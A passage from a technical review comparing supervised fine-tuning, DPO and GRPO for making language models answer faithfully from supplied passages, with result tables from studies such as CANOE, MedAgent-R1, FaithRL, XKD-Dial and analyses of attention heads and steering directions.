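SFT helped on ConFiQA but hurt on most of the other tests. On FollowRAG, a benchmark made up of the four tests with retrieved passages, Llama's average fell from 44.8 to 21.0 and Qwen's from 45.3 to 41.7. The training passages were tidy and always contained the answer, whereas real search results are noisy and sometimes don't contain it. SFT also lowered faithfulness on all three long-form tests, which is not very surprising because the models had been trained only on short answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning and long answers would have been a much better control.

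Context-DPO taught both models to follow false passages, but they did worse on FaithEval's multiple-choice questions than they had before the training. This suggests that narrow training can make models less faithful when the question format changes.

CANOE's lead over the other methods is probably somewhat inflated. Si and colleagues tested it with its training prompt, which asks the model to reason first, but used other prompts for the baselines. They don't report how the untrained models perform with CANOE's prompt. The training facts also use the same 41 relations as ConFiQA and FiQA, such as capitals and spouses, so those two tests are close to the training data. The headline gain for Llama is 22.6 points, measured by exact matching, so some of it may come from the model learning to answer in a few words. The gain is 16.2 points when any output containing the right answer counts as correct.

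For Llama, the team also ran plain GRPO on the same data, without the long answer and its proxy reward. FollowRAG counts as one test in the averages below. GPT-4o scored the quality of the long outputs.

| Training | Short answers: accuracy | Long outputs: faithfulness | Long outputs: quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 66.6 | 64.3 |
| SFT | 52.0 | 63.9 | – |
| Context-DPO | 55.2 | 67.5 | – |
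| Plain GRPO | 66.6 | – | 23.5 |
| CANOE | 73.1 | 74.6 | 79.7 |

On the same questions, plain GRPO raised short-answer accuracy by 14.7 points, while SFT raised it by 0.1. But plain GRPO also reduced long outputs to fragments. When asked to summarise an article about a struggling comedy club's recovery, the model replied "Comedy clubs". Si and colleagues left out its faithfulness score because the measure is meaningless for such fragments. The proxy reward is a weak test of whether the source supports an answer, but it kept the model writing full sentences.

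The mix of questions also mattered. Replacing the counterfactual questions with factual ones lowered short-answer accuracy from 73.1 to 67.8 and long-form faithfulness from 74.6 to 69.7. The comparison of CANOE with SFT, like EvidenceRL's, used parallel runs.

### Reinforcement learning after SFT

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) applied GRPO after SFT on the same task. Their model answers medical exam questions and finds its own sources by searching clinical guidelines, research abstracts and a database of medical facts. It then writes a summary of the evidence, with a citation for each claim, before giving its answer.

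The SFT examples came from GPT-4o and a larger Qwen model working together. The team kept the 38,000 that reached the right answer and that an NLI classifier judged to be faithful on average. They then ran GRPO on 12,000 other questions with the reward

$$R = g \cdot r_{\text{acc}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{faith}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{concise}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer, $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that return something relevant, and $r_{\text{concise}}$ is a penalty for searching too often. To compute $r_{\text{faith}}$, the NLI classifier checks each claim against the sources it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average score and the gate $g$ is 1. If any claim scores 0.7 or lower, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is −0.5 and $g$ is 0, so a correct answer earns nothing.

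For example, take a correct answer whose three claims score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95. The first two terms of the reward give 1 + 0.44 = 1.44. If the second claim scored 0.60 instead, they would give −0.25. EvidenceRL's reward, by contrast, still gives a badly supported answer full credit for being correct.

A claim in the table below counts as fabricated if it has no citation or if none of its cited sources supports it. Coverage is an F1 score that measures how well the claims match those that three physicians thought a faithful summary should contain.

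| Version | Accuracy (%) | Fabricated claims (%) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6 | 16.5 | 65.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO for accuracy only | 74.6 | 31.8 | 58.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO with the full reward but no gate | 75.0 | 12.8 | 74.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO with the full reward | 75.1 | 4.7 | 82.6 |

GRPO with the full reward cut fabricated claims by 11.8 points, or about 70%, compared with the SFT checkpoint it started from. Extra training alone was not the reason, since the accuracy-only run doubled the fabrication rate. Poor SFT data is also an unlikely explanation, because the team had already filtered the examples for faithfulness. The model didn't reduce fabrication just by saying less, as its coverage rose by 17.5 points. Word overlap with the sources rose only slightly (ROUGE-L from 0.31 to 0.34), so copying wasn't the main reason.

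GPT-5.5 scored these results, while a separate classifier supplied the reward. Two physicians also checked 300 claims and found fabrication rates of 29.9% for the accuracy-only version and 5.2% for the full version. These rates are very close to those from GPT-5.5, which is odd because the sample was supposed to contain extra claims that GPT-5.5 had flagged. Chen and colleagues treat the physicians' check as evidence only of the direction and rough size of the gap between the two versions.

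It is less clear how much the claims themselves improved. Uncited claims count as fabricated, so a model can lower its fabrication rate just by citing more consistently, and the paper doesn't separate the two kinds of failure. The team also didn't try continuing SFT on the model's own best-supported answers, which might have produced some of the same gain. Still, this is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add faithfulness after decent SFT on the same task.

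### Rewarding steps and refusals

In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require facts from several supplied documents. Sometimes a necessary document is missing, and the model should decline to answer. Let $x$ be the share of questions the starting model gets right and $y$ the share it gets wrong. During training, the reward is $+y$ for a right answer or a justified refusal, 0 for a needless refusal, and $-x$ for a wrong answer.

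Llama 3.1 8B got 54.1% right and 32.8% wrong on MuSiQue, the dataset used for training. With those figures, and a probability $p$ of being right, trying to answer an answerable question earns

$$0.328\,p - 0.541\,(1 - p)$$

on average. This is positive only if $p$ is above 62%, so below that level the model does better to decline. For Qwen2.5 7B, which made fewer errors to begin with, the threshold is 78%.

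The method also uses a verifier to check whether the required evidence supports each reasoning step. Training makes only the supported steps more likely in responses that score above the group's average, and only the unsupported steps less likely in responses that score below it.

Gui and colleagues compared this with two forms of SFT that teach a model when to decline. The table gives averages over three sets of questions:

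| Training | Llama 3.1 8B (%): right / wrong / needlessly declined | Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 / 30.4 / 7.3 | 67.8 / 16.2 / 16.0 |
| SFT (R-Tuning) | 62.3 / 12.0 / 25.7 | 63.2 / 16.9 / 19.9 |
| SFT (CRaFT) | 57.1 / 10.4 / 32.5 | 58.0 / 8.8 / 33.2 |
| GRPO for correctness | 80.7 / 16.1 / 3.2 | 82.8 / 14.4 / 2.8 |
| FaithRL | 84.3 / 9.8 / 5.9 | 82.4 / 7.3 / 10.3 |

CRaFT gave almost as few wrong answers as FaithRL, but it did so by needlessly declining a third of the questions, while FaithRL answered far more. Neither SFT method taught the models to reason from the documents, so SFT on well-supported reasoning would have been a more direct comparison, especially since FaithRL needs data in which the required evidence is already marked.

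Most of FaithRL's drop in wrong answers came from its outcome reward. For Qwen, that reward alone cut wrong answers from 14.4% to 8.8%, and adding the step checks cut them to 7.3%. The step checks also brought right answers back up from 79.8% to 82.4%, and they seemed to change the reasoning. The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, but it hardly improved with GRPO for correctness.

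### More support, or fewer claims?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, directly rewarded long answers for being supported by a source document. They wrote questions about long web documents and used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to split each answer into claims and check them against the document. An answer earned 1 if the document supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for containing little information.

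On FACTS Grounding, both of their models improved a lot:

| Model | Fully supported answers (%) | Supported claims (%) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, before / after | 35.0 / 79.4 | 85.2 / 94.0 | 14.2 / 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before / after | 47.1 / 79.4 | 83.6 / 93.1 | 8.5 / 4.2 |

The models' answers also contained far fewer claims after training. MiMo's went from 14.2 claims per answer, about 12 of them supported, to 5.4, about 5 of them supported. Some of the rise in fully supported answers must come from this, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to include an unsupported one. If errors were independent, the drop in claims alone would raise the share of fully supported answers from 10% to 42%. That estimate is rough, because errors evidently cluster, since the actual share before training was 35%. Still, the rise in the share of claims that were supported,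 from 85.2% to 94.0%, is a better guide to the improvement than the rise in fully supported answers from 35.0% to 79.4%.

The reward makes this outcome likely. A detailed answer can score at most 0.2 more than a bare one for being informative, but a single unsupported claim lowers its score by a full point. Adding detail therefore raises the expected reward only if it reduces the chance that every claim is supported by less than 20 percentage points. The team also tried a stronger incentive for detail, based on how the number of claims compared with the number before training. Answers got longer again, but accuracy was the lowest of the three versions.

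GPT-OSS-120B both supplied the reward and scored this test, so the gains may partly reflect errors it misses. Wang, Yang and colleagues did not run a comparison with SFT. They applied reinforcement learning directly to the released models, and MiMo's developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning for reasoning.

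## When does reinforcement learning after fine-tuning add almost nothing?

Reinforcement learning adds little when SFT has already pushed the measured score to its limit, when a model's sampled answers all earn the same reward, or when the reward doesn't depend on the source. A small study can also miss a real gain. Two 2026 studies ran GRPO after SFT on the same grounded task and found almost no change in faithfulness. More than one of these explanations could apply to each study.

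### GRPO after citation training

XKD-Dial (March 2026) trains models to converse in English and Hindi while citing numbered passages from the prompt. Training has four stages: translation training, SFT on English dialogue with citations, SFT on dialogue in both languages, and GRPO. Its developers tested six models before training and after every stage. Three are Flan-T5 models, which are encoder-decoders, meaning that one network reads the prompt and another writes the answer. The other three are decoder-only, like most current language models.

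The table shows the percentage of responses that an automatic measure counted as hallucinations after each stage:

| Model | Untrained | Translation | English SFT | Bilingual SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Base (250M) | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Flan-T5-Large (780M) | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 1.1 | 1.1 | Empty outputs | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.5 | 66.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
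| Gemma 2 2B | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

GRPO could not improve on 0.0%. But two other scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1, had room to rise and hardly moved either:

| Model | Citation F1: before / after GRPO | Factual consistency: before / after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Base | 0.902 / 0.902 | 0.096 / 0.098 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.896 / 0.895 | 0.084 / 0.084 |
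| Flan-T5-XL | 0.898 / 0.898 | 0.095 / 0.095 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.362 / 0.359 | 0.401 / 0.393 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.903 / 0.903 | 0.226 / 0.229 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.768 / 0.772 | 0.151 / 0.155 |

The GRPO stage was short, running for 500 steps with groups of four, or 2,000 sampled answers in all. By comparison, bilingual SFT gave Flan-T5-Base 4,000 updates on 64 examples each. The largest weight in the reward, 10, was on a penalty for fabricated citations, such as citing passage 5 when the prompt contains only three. If the models almost never fabricated citations after SFT, this penalty could do little to change their behavior.

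The average reward ended below its peak for five of the six models. The paper takes this as a sign of instability, but the highest of many noisy values will usually exceed the last one even if the model never changes. More strangely, the estimated KL divergence for Mistral settled around −2.0. A true KL divergence cannot be negative, so the run may have contained a bug.

### What does a hallucination rate of zero mean?

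The paper reports that an NLI classifier measured both factual consistency and the hallucination rate, defined as the share of responses with unsupported claims. The two results are hard to reconcile, because Flan-T5-Large had a hallucination rate of zero but a consistency score of only 0.084. Conversational phrasing may lower the consistency score somewhat, but the hallucination rate probably counts only a narrow kind of error, perhaps the fabricated citations that the reward penalised.

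One of the paper's examples supports this suspicion. After bilingual SFT, Llama had an English hallucination rate of 0.0%. Yet it confirmed a restaurant booking with the reference number 1ZQDOZ1A, which it had almost certainly made up, when the expected reply gave ENOALFAV.

English citation F1 also had a ceiling. Flan-T5-Base scored 0.960 before any training, and every model except Llama, which cited nothing in English, scored 0.980 after bilingual SFT. The measure is probably undemanding, since such different models got the same score.

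The source-removal test is more informative. On 100 examples, the researchers removed the cited passage and measured the share of citations that disappeared. In the two smaller Flan-T5 models, that share rose from about 65% before training to 89% and 91% after bilingual SFT. In Flan-T5-XL, it fell from 96% to 81%. GRPO did not change the results for any of these three models. In Mistral, the share fell from 77% to zero, so the model kept citing the removed passages, and GRPO did not fix this.

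The paper concludes that decoder-only models learn to cite without using the source, but its evidence for this comes from Mistral alone. Gemma also scored zero, but it had largely stopped citing on these 100 examples, so its score is weak evidence either way. Llama, which is also decoder-only, scored 72% after bilingual SFT and 63% after GRPO.

The researchers tested only one GRPO configuration and did no human evaluation, and they don't claim that the result holds generally. They suggest trying a weaker KL penalty, more training steps and a finer-grained reward.

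### When every answer earns the same reward

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all its sampled answers earn the same reward. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 give advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, but rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 1 all give advantages of 0, even though the model did well.

If each answer earns the reward with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ answers in a group agree is

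$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If a model meets a requirement with probability $p$, all four responses in a group of four will pass or all four will fail 12.5% of the time when $p = 0.5$, 66% when $p = 0.9$ and 96% when $p = 0.99$. Only groups with mixed results provide a training signal about that requirement, so at $p = 0.99$ only about 20 of 500 groups will do so.

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on each. They found that 59% of groups of four would give no signal, compared with 17% of groups of 64. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that 28% to 45% of groups of eight gave no signal in actual training runs on mathematics. Across 245 runs, those with more such groups in the first 100 steps ended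 with lower accuracy. Model size explains some of this, since small models fail more often and also finish with lower accuracy. But when He, Sun and colleagues changed the calculation so that unanimous groups also produced an update, accuracy rose by 4 to 6 points at every model size, which suggests that the lost signal mattered.

Rewards with several graded parts rarely tie exactly, but GRPO can turn a tiny difference into a full-sized update because it divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.99 give the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 0, which are +0.58 for the first three answers and −1.73 for the last. Such a small difference may be only noise in an NLI score. XKD-Dial's reward included factual consistency, so some of its groups may have taught the model mostly noise.

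SFT can remove the variation that GRPO needs. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, trained a 3B coding model for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the SFT data, then applied the same GRPO recipe to each version. Longer SFT raised first-attempt accuracy before GRPO from 15.1% to 18.7%, but lowered the best share of problems solved within ten attempts during GRPO from 80.6% to 48.1%. The longer-trained versions gave less varied answers, which gave GRPO fewer differences to learn from. A 6.7B model from another family did not show this effect, probably because it solved enough problems to keep both correct and incorrect answers in its groups. XKD-Dial made up to three passes in each of its earlier stages, so its models may also have had little variety left.

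### Better labels, but no better evidence

In *ChestPheNoT*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to extract 13 kinds of finding from chest X-ray reports. The models label each finding as present, absent or uncertain and quote the report as evidence. The SFT labels came from CheXbert, an existing labelling program. A 72B model generated candidate quotations, and the team kept only those that matched the report word for word.

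GRPO continued from the SFT checkpoint with groups of 16. Its reward was

$$R = 0.7 \cdot \text{match} + 0.15 \cdot \text{format}$$

where match is the average of precision and recall for the findings and their statuses. Suppose the reference lists four findings and the model returns three, two of them correct. Precision is 0.67, recall is 0.50 and match is 0.58, so a correctly formatted output earns 0.56. The evidence field must not be empty, but the reward is the same whether the quotation proves the finding or has nothing to do with it.

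The table shows F1 for detecting findings that are present, in percent, on three sets of reports that people had labelled:

| Model | Familiar reports: SFT / GRPO | Same source, different labelling scheme | Another institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 83.0 / 82.7 | 79.1 / 79.9 | 75.2 / 78.1 |
| 1.5B | 83.7 / 84.0 | 79.5 / 79.5 | 79.6 / 81.1 |
| 3B | 84.2 / 84.2 | 79.8 / 81.3 | 82.3 / 84.6 |
| Change for 3B (95% interval) | −0.7 to +0.6 | +0.5 to +2.7 | −0.1 to +4.6 |

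GRPO made no real difference on familiar reports, and the interval for the 3B model excludes a gain of even one point. A ceiling on achievable scores can't fully explain this, because CheXbert reached 88.1 on the same reports. All three models improved by 1.5 to 2.9 points on reports from another institution, but the interval for the 3B model just includes zero.

Yu and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and treat GRPO as an optional refinement. They trained each configuration once, so the intervals reflect the choice of test reports but not variation between training runs. They also didn't continue SFT for as long as GRPO ran, so extra training alone might explain some of the gain.

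The quality of the evidence did not measurably change. On the reports from another institution, GPT-4.1 judged whether each quotation supported its finding. It accepted 83.4% of quotations after SFT and 82.4% after GRPO. On the 565 findings that both versions reported, the figures were 85.0% and 85.1%. With that many findings, a change of more than about 4 points is unlikely, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed.

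The models still had room to improve after GRPO. The judge accepted 89% of their quotations for present findings and 96% for absent ones, but only 42% for uncertain ones. Part of that shortfall arose because the models often quoted words like "stable", which the human labelling scheme counts as a sign of uncertainty but the judge's instructions do not.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation for a null result calls for a different test:

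| Explanation | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The score is at its ceiling | Rescore the same outputs with a stricter measure or human annotators, and add harder sources |
| Rewards don't vary within groups | Record how often each part of the reward ties, then retrain with larger groups, more varied sampling or harder prompts |
| The reward doesn't target support | Add a reward for support and keep everything else the same |
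| The study is too small | Repeat the training with more seeds, add test items and report the interval |

GRPO often adds less after better SFT, even when the score is far from 100%. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) applied GRPO to three SFT checkpoints on a task without supplied sources. The two weaker ones started at 23.0% and 25.6% and gained 3.8 and 3.0 points at their best step, but only 0.8 and 1.4 by the end of training. The strongest started at 35.2% and did not improve significantly. In *AFDBench* (2026), by contrast, SFT on weather forecasts left every score unchanged, and GRPO then raised grounding in the input data from 0.881 to 0.940. Since SFT had no measurable effect there, the gain is weak evidence of what GRPO adds after SFT that works.

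*RSAT* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) provides the clearest test of the reward's effect. Its models answer questions about tables and cite a cell for each step of reasoning. After SFT, about 99% of the cited cells existed, but the average faithfulness score was only 0.22. GRPO with an NLI reward for support raised it to 0.83. Without that part of the reward, the two largest models' scores fell from 0.98 to 0.12 and from 0.97 to 0.03.

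The same classifier supplied the reward and the score, so the true gain may be smaller. But RSAT's run took only 250 steps, half as many as XKD-Dial's, so a short run doesn't by itself explain XKD-Dial's null result. The learning rate might explain it, since RSAT's was ten times as high as in XKD-Dial's Flan-T5 runs. A reward for individual claims also helped in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a study of customer support. GRPO gave lower hallucination rates there than the SFT baseline, whether it started from an SFT checkpoint or from the off-the-shelf model.

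Small studies are a common problem in this literature. Gupta and Gupta found that the intervals for two of their GRPO variants included zero over four seeds. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies whether written reasoning reflects a model's decisions, results varied more between training runs than between rewards. XKD-Dial trained each model once, but it had 7,500 test examples and found almost no change in any of six models, so its null result is fairly convincing for that one recipe. ChestPheNoT's result on reports from another institution is less certain, because it comes from 200 reports and is consistent with a gain of anywhere from zero to almost 5 points.

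## Do later stages create a new ability or strengthen an existing one?

A model that answers from memory when a passage in the prompt contradicts that memory may be unable to use the passage, or it may have the ability but often fail to use it. Later training would have to create the ability in the first case, but only make the model use it more often in the second. For short questions, the evidence mostly favours the second explanation. Much of it comes from Gupta and Gupta, who trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with nine recipes and then examined their internals to see what had changed.

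### Nine recipes from one model

Four of the five GRPO variants were trained on HotpotQA, whose questions come with ordinary, true passages. The fifth was trained on passages that contradict the model's memory.

The main test used the 1,089 CounterFact facts that the starting model knew. Each prompt states a false version of a fact and then begins the sentence again, as in "The Forth Bridge opened in 1895. The Forth Bridge opened in", for the model to complete. The update rate is the share of decided answers that follow the prompt.

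| Recipe | Training signal | Update rate (%) | Average change over four seeds, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.8 | – |
| GRPO, answers | Reward for matching the right answer | 56.9 | +0.6 (0.0 to +1.2) |
| GRPO, evidence prompt | Same reward, with a prompt that stresses evidence | 59.5 | +1.7 (−0.8 to +4.1) |
| GRPO, citations | Extra reward for citing the right passages | 56.3 | One seed only |
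| GRPO, passage effect | Extra reward if the passage makes the answer more probable | 57.7 | One seed only |
| GRPO, conflicts | Reward for giving a false passage's answer | 56.6 | One seed only |
| SFT, no conflicts | Ordinary examples | 58.3 | About +1.9 |
| SFT, mixture | Conflicting, ordinary and irrelevant passages | 60.2 | +4.7 (+4.1 to +5.4) |
| SFT, conflicts | 78% conflicts, 22% ordinary examples | 62.0 | +6.3 |
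| DPO | Preference pairs from ConFiQA | 64.6 | +9.2 (+8.4 to +9.9) |

GRPO improved the score used as the reward. With the plain answer reward, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on HotpotQA rose from 44.2% to 56.3%. The same training added 10.4 points in a 3B Qwen model and 8.1 in a 3B Llama, but the update rate hardly changed in either. One likely reason is that HotpotQA's passages are true, so a model that already knows the answer can earn the reward from memory.

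For the two GRPO variants with four seeds, an equivalence test put the effect within 4.4 points of zero. That margin is the lead of SFT with conflicts over SFT without them (interval 3.4 to 5.5). It is fairly wide, and it was not chosen independently, since it came from the same experiment. The 90% interval for the evidence prompt still reaches about 3.5 points. The test therefore supports the claim that these variants added less than SFT with conflicts did, but not that they added nothing.

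The type of data seems to explain much of the difference between SFT and GRPO. SFT on data without conflicts gained only about 1.9 points, close to the 1.7-point gain from GRPO with the evidence prompt. The only GRPO variant trained on conflicts scored 56.6%, compared with 62.0% for conflict SFT. This is the fairest comparison here, but the GRPO figure comes from a single seed.

### DPO's large gain on ConFiQA

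On ConFiQA's simple questions, DPO brought five models from three families to nearly the same high score:

| Model | Update rate before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.2 | 96.1 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.6 | 96.9 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.2 | 98.0 | 48.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 58.6 | 94.2 | 35.6 |

This replicates the large gains that Context-DPO reported. Chance does not plausibly explain the result, since the interval over four seeds for the 1.5B model runs from 37.0 to 38.2 points.

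But DPO had trained on pairs from ConFiQA. For the 1.5B model, the gain shrank to about 9 points on CounterFact and 3.2 points on FaithEval (from 68.4% to 71.6%). Conflict SFT reached 70.5% on FaithEval, and with Llama it slightly beat DPO, 78.4% to 77.9%. DPO also had more training data and made three passes through it, compared with two for SFT. The study therefore shows that this DPO recipe worked better than these SFT recipes on questions like its training data, but not that the DPO loss was the reason.

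The gain is also smaller, 29 points instead of 38, when undecided answers are included. On 137 ConFiQA questions that the 1.5B model could answer from memory, the share of all answers that gave only the passage's version rose from 46.7% to 75.9%. DPO also lowered the HotpotQA score in the larger models, by 3 points in the 3B Qwen and by 9.5 in Llama.

### Would SFT first have helped GRPO?

GRPO may have failed because the model rarely produced the wanted answer during training. To test this, Gupta and Gupta first fine-tuned the model on 200 examples and then ran the same GRPO recipe from that checkpoint. This is the study's only true sequence of SFT followed by GRPO. The short SFT stage raised the update rate by 2.3 points ($p = 0.012$), and GRPO added another 0.1 points ($p = 0.91$).

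The training rewards help explain the result. For 61.3% of training questions, all eight sampled answers earned the same reward, so GRPO could learn almost nothing from those questions. In most of these ties, all eight answers probably failed, since only 38.0% of training questions had at least one sample with the passage's answer.

SFT raised that 38.0% to 45.3%, but in about 62% of the groups, all eight samples still tied. If 54.7% of questions had no good sample, then at least about 7% must have had eight equally good ones. SFT had apparently turned some groups in which every sample failed into groups in which every sample succeeded.

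On 97.8% of the test questions, by contrast, the untrained model gave the passage's answer at least once in eight attempts. It could already follow almost all of these passages, but did so inconsistently.

The warm-start result comes from one GRPO recipe after very little SFT, and the reward still didn't depend on following the passage. The result is compatible with the large gain that MedAgent-R1 got after SFT by rewarding supported claims. A warm start that left fewer tied groups might also have worked better.

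### The same attention heads

The update rate doesn't measure how a model changed internally, so Gupta and Gupta also experimented on the models' internal activity. The 1.5B model has 336 attention heads, the units in each layer that move information between tokens. In the first experiment, they switched off one head at a time and measured how far the model's preference shifted between the passage's answer and the remembered one. They listed the eight most important heads in the starting model, then repeated the search from scratch in models trained with six of the nine recipes.

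Each trained model shared seven or eight of its top eight heads with the starting model. Two random sets of eight would share about 0.2 heads on average. When the task was to recall a fact without a contradictory passage, the top eight heads were completely different. Switching off the eight conflict heads together reversed the model's preference on 84.3% of conflict questions but only 0.8% of recall questions, so these heads seem to be specific to conflict questions.

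The overlap means little for GRPO because GRPO had hardly changed the model's behaviour. It means more for DPO and conflict SFT, but a list of the top eight heads can't show whether training also led the model to use other heads that matter less individually.

An earlier study, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), also found that training strengthened an existing mechanism and added to it. The models read a list of objects in boxes and had to say what one box contained. In Llama-7B, 72 heads could do the task alone with 66% accuracy. After fine-tuning on arithmetic, the full model reached 82% and the same 72 heads reached about 73%, so slightly less than half of the improvement appeared in the original heads. A new search of the fine-tuned models found 175 heads, including most of the original 72.

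### A direction for following the passage

The second experiment used the model's internal state, a list of 1,536 numbers that the model updates at every layer. Gupta and Gupta recorded this state at the last token of each prompt, in layer 21 of 28. They averaged it over the questions on which the starting model followed the passage, did the same for those on which it followed memory, and subtracted:

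$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{passage}} - \bar{h}_{\text{memory}}$$

If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), and only the first number would distinguish the two kinds of answer. The researchers could then push any model towards or away from the passage by changing its state $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

where $\lVert d \rVert$ is the length of $d$. A positive $\alpha$ adds the direction and a negative one subtracts it. They estimated $d$ before any training, so it could not reflect anything that training later created.

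The direction barely changed during training. At DPO's first saved checkpoint, a fifth of the way through, the model had made about 92% of its eventual gain on ConFiQA. Yet the direction estimated from that checkpoint had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, where 1 means identical.

The next table shows what happened when the researchers pushed each model along the grounding direction or along a random direction by the same distance. The figures are the percentage of ConFiQA answers that gave only the passage's version:

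| Model and push | Random direction | Grounding direction |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 1.5B, added | 46.0 | 56.9 |
| Untrained 7B, added | 33.7 | 43.4 |
| DPO 1.5B, subtracted | 70.1 | 42.5 |
| Conflict SFT 1.5B, subtracted | 67.2 | 26.7 |
| DPO 3B, subtracted | 65.5 | 49.3 |
| DPO 7B, subtracted | 70.1 | 52.6 |
| DPO Llama 3B, subtracted | 79.2 | 59.5 |

Subtracting the direction clearly made the trained models follow the passage less. The paper concludes that the gains from training depend on this direction, but the test doesn't isolate those gains. The untrained 1.5B model scored 46.7% with no push, while the conflict SFT model scored only 26.7% after subtraction. Subtraction must therefore have disabled some of the ability that the model had before training, as one would expect if the direction is a general switch between passage and memory. Subtraction also made the answers less decisive.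 In the 1.5B DPO model, 41% of answers matched both versions or neither, compared with 27% after a random push.

### How much of DPO's gain can steering reproduce?

Adding the direction to the untrained model is a better test of whether the ability was already there, since no training takes place. A larger push worked better up to a point, but it also disturbed the model more. The researchers required the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions to stay below 0.1, and they checked general knowledge, science questions and recall without a passage. The largest push they tried that met these conditions raised the share of passage-only answers from 46.7% to 56.9%. DPO reached 75.9% on the same questions, so steering recovered

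$$\frac{56.9 - 46.7}{75.9 - 46.7} \approx 35\%$$

of DPO's gain. A stronger push recovered 40% but broke the KL limit.

These percentages come from 137 questions, and the 35% amounts to 14 extra answers that followed the passage. No answer got worse, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

Prompting alone produced about 30% of DPO's gain. When the prompt presented the passage as Bob's opinion, the model scored 55.5% without further training. This may be the simplest evidence that the ability already existed, since a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Tang and colleagues' SSFO results also fit this explanation, because the model itself generated the preferred answers in the training pairs.

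About 65% of the gain remains unexplained. It could come from existing mechanisms that an intervention in one layer can't reproduce, or from new ones. Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that finding one stable direction and one stable set of heads doesn't rule out new computation elsewhere in the model.

Another result suggests that DPO mostly changed answers where the starting model was already close to following the passage. Among the questions on which the starting model did not follow the passage, DPO tended to change the answer when that model had already given the passage's answer a relatively high probability. This probability predicted which answers would change with an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.636 for the grounding direction.

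### Does the measure hold up?

Most of these scores come from a string-matching program, which can mislabel an output that gives one answer and later mentions the other. Gupta and Gupta compared its labels on 400 outputs with those of a 14B language-model judge, and 65% matched. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.507, where 1 is perfect agreement.

One of the researchers then labelled 100 outputs without seeing either automatic label. On the 60 outputs where the program and the judge disagreed, the researcher's label matched the judge's 39 times and the program's 14 times, so the program is evidently less reliable than the judge.

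DPO's advantage also appears in the judge's labels, where the share of answers following the passage rose from 45% to 61% on CounterFact and from 46% to 70% on ConFiQA. The differences between GRPO and SFT are only a few points, and only the program measured them. Random labelling errors would probably not produce such consistent results over four seeds, but a recipe that changed how much the model rambles could shift the score without changing which source it follows.

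### What counts as existing?

In this study, "existing" means present after Qwen's, Meta's or Microsoft's own instruction tuning. The makers may have created the ability then.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, report evidence from models that had not been through instruction tuning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "Paris is in England", asked where Paris is, and told it to use or ignore the context. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on this task and found a single direction in layer 16 that controlled the choice. Then they removed the instruction and set the direction by hand. A model got credit for a question only if it answered England with one setting and France with the other.

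The fine-tuned model succeeded on 83% of questions. The ordinary instruction-tuned model, which had never trained on the task, succeeded on 73% with the same direction. The raw pretrained model scored 0% without examples, but with ten worked examples in the prompt it outperformed the fine-tuned model. Pretraining had apparently already produced the switch, although the raw model needed examples to perform the task. Similar directions worked in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

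This makes it less likely that instruction tuning creates the ability from nothing. But the largest models in both studies had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and both studies used questions with short answers. Minder and colleagues found that models did better when they could copy the answer from the context than when they had to reason from it.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities in general?

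A larger debate concerns mathematics and programming. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem is

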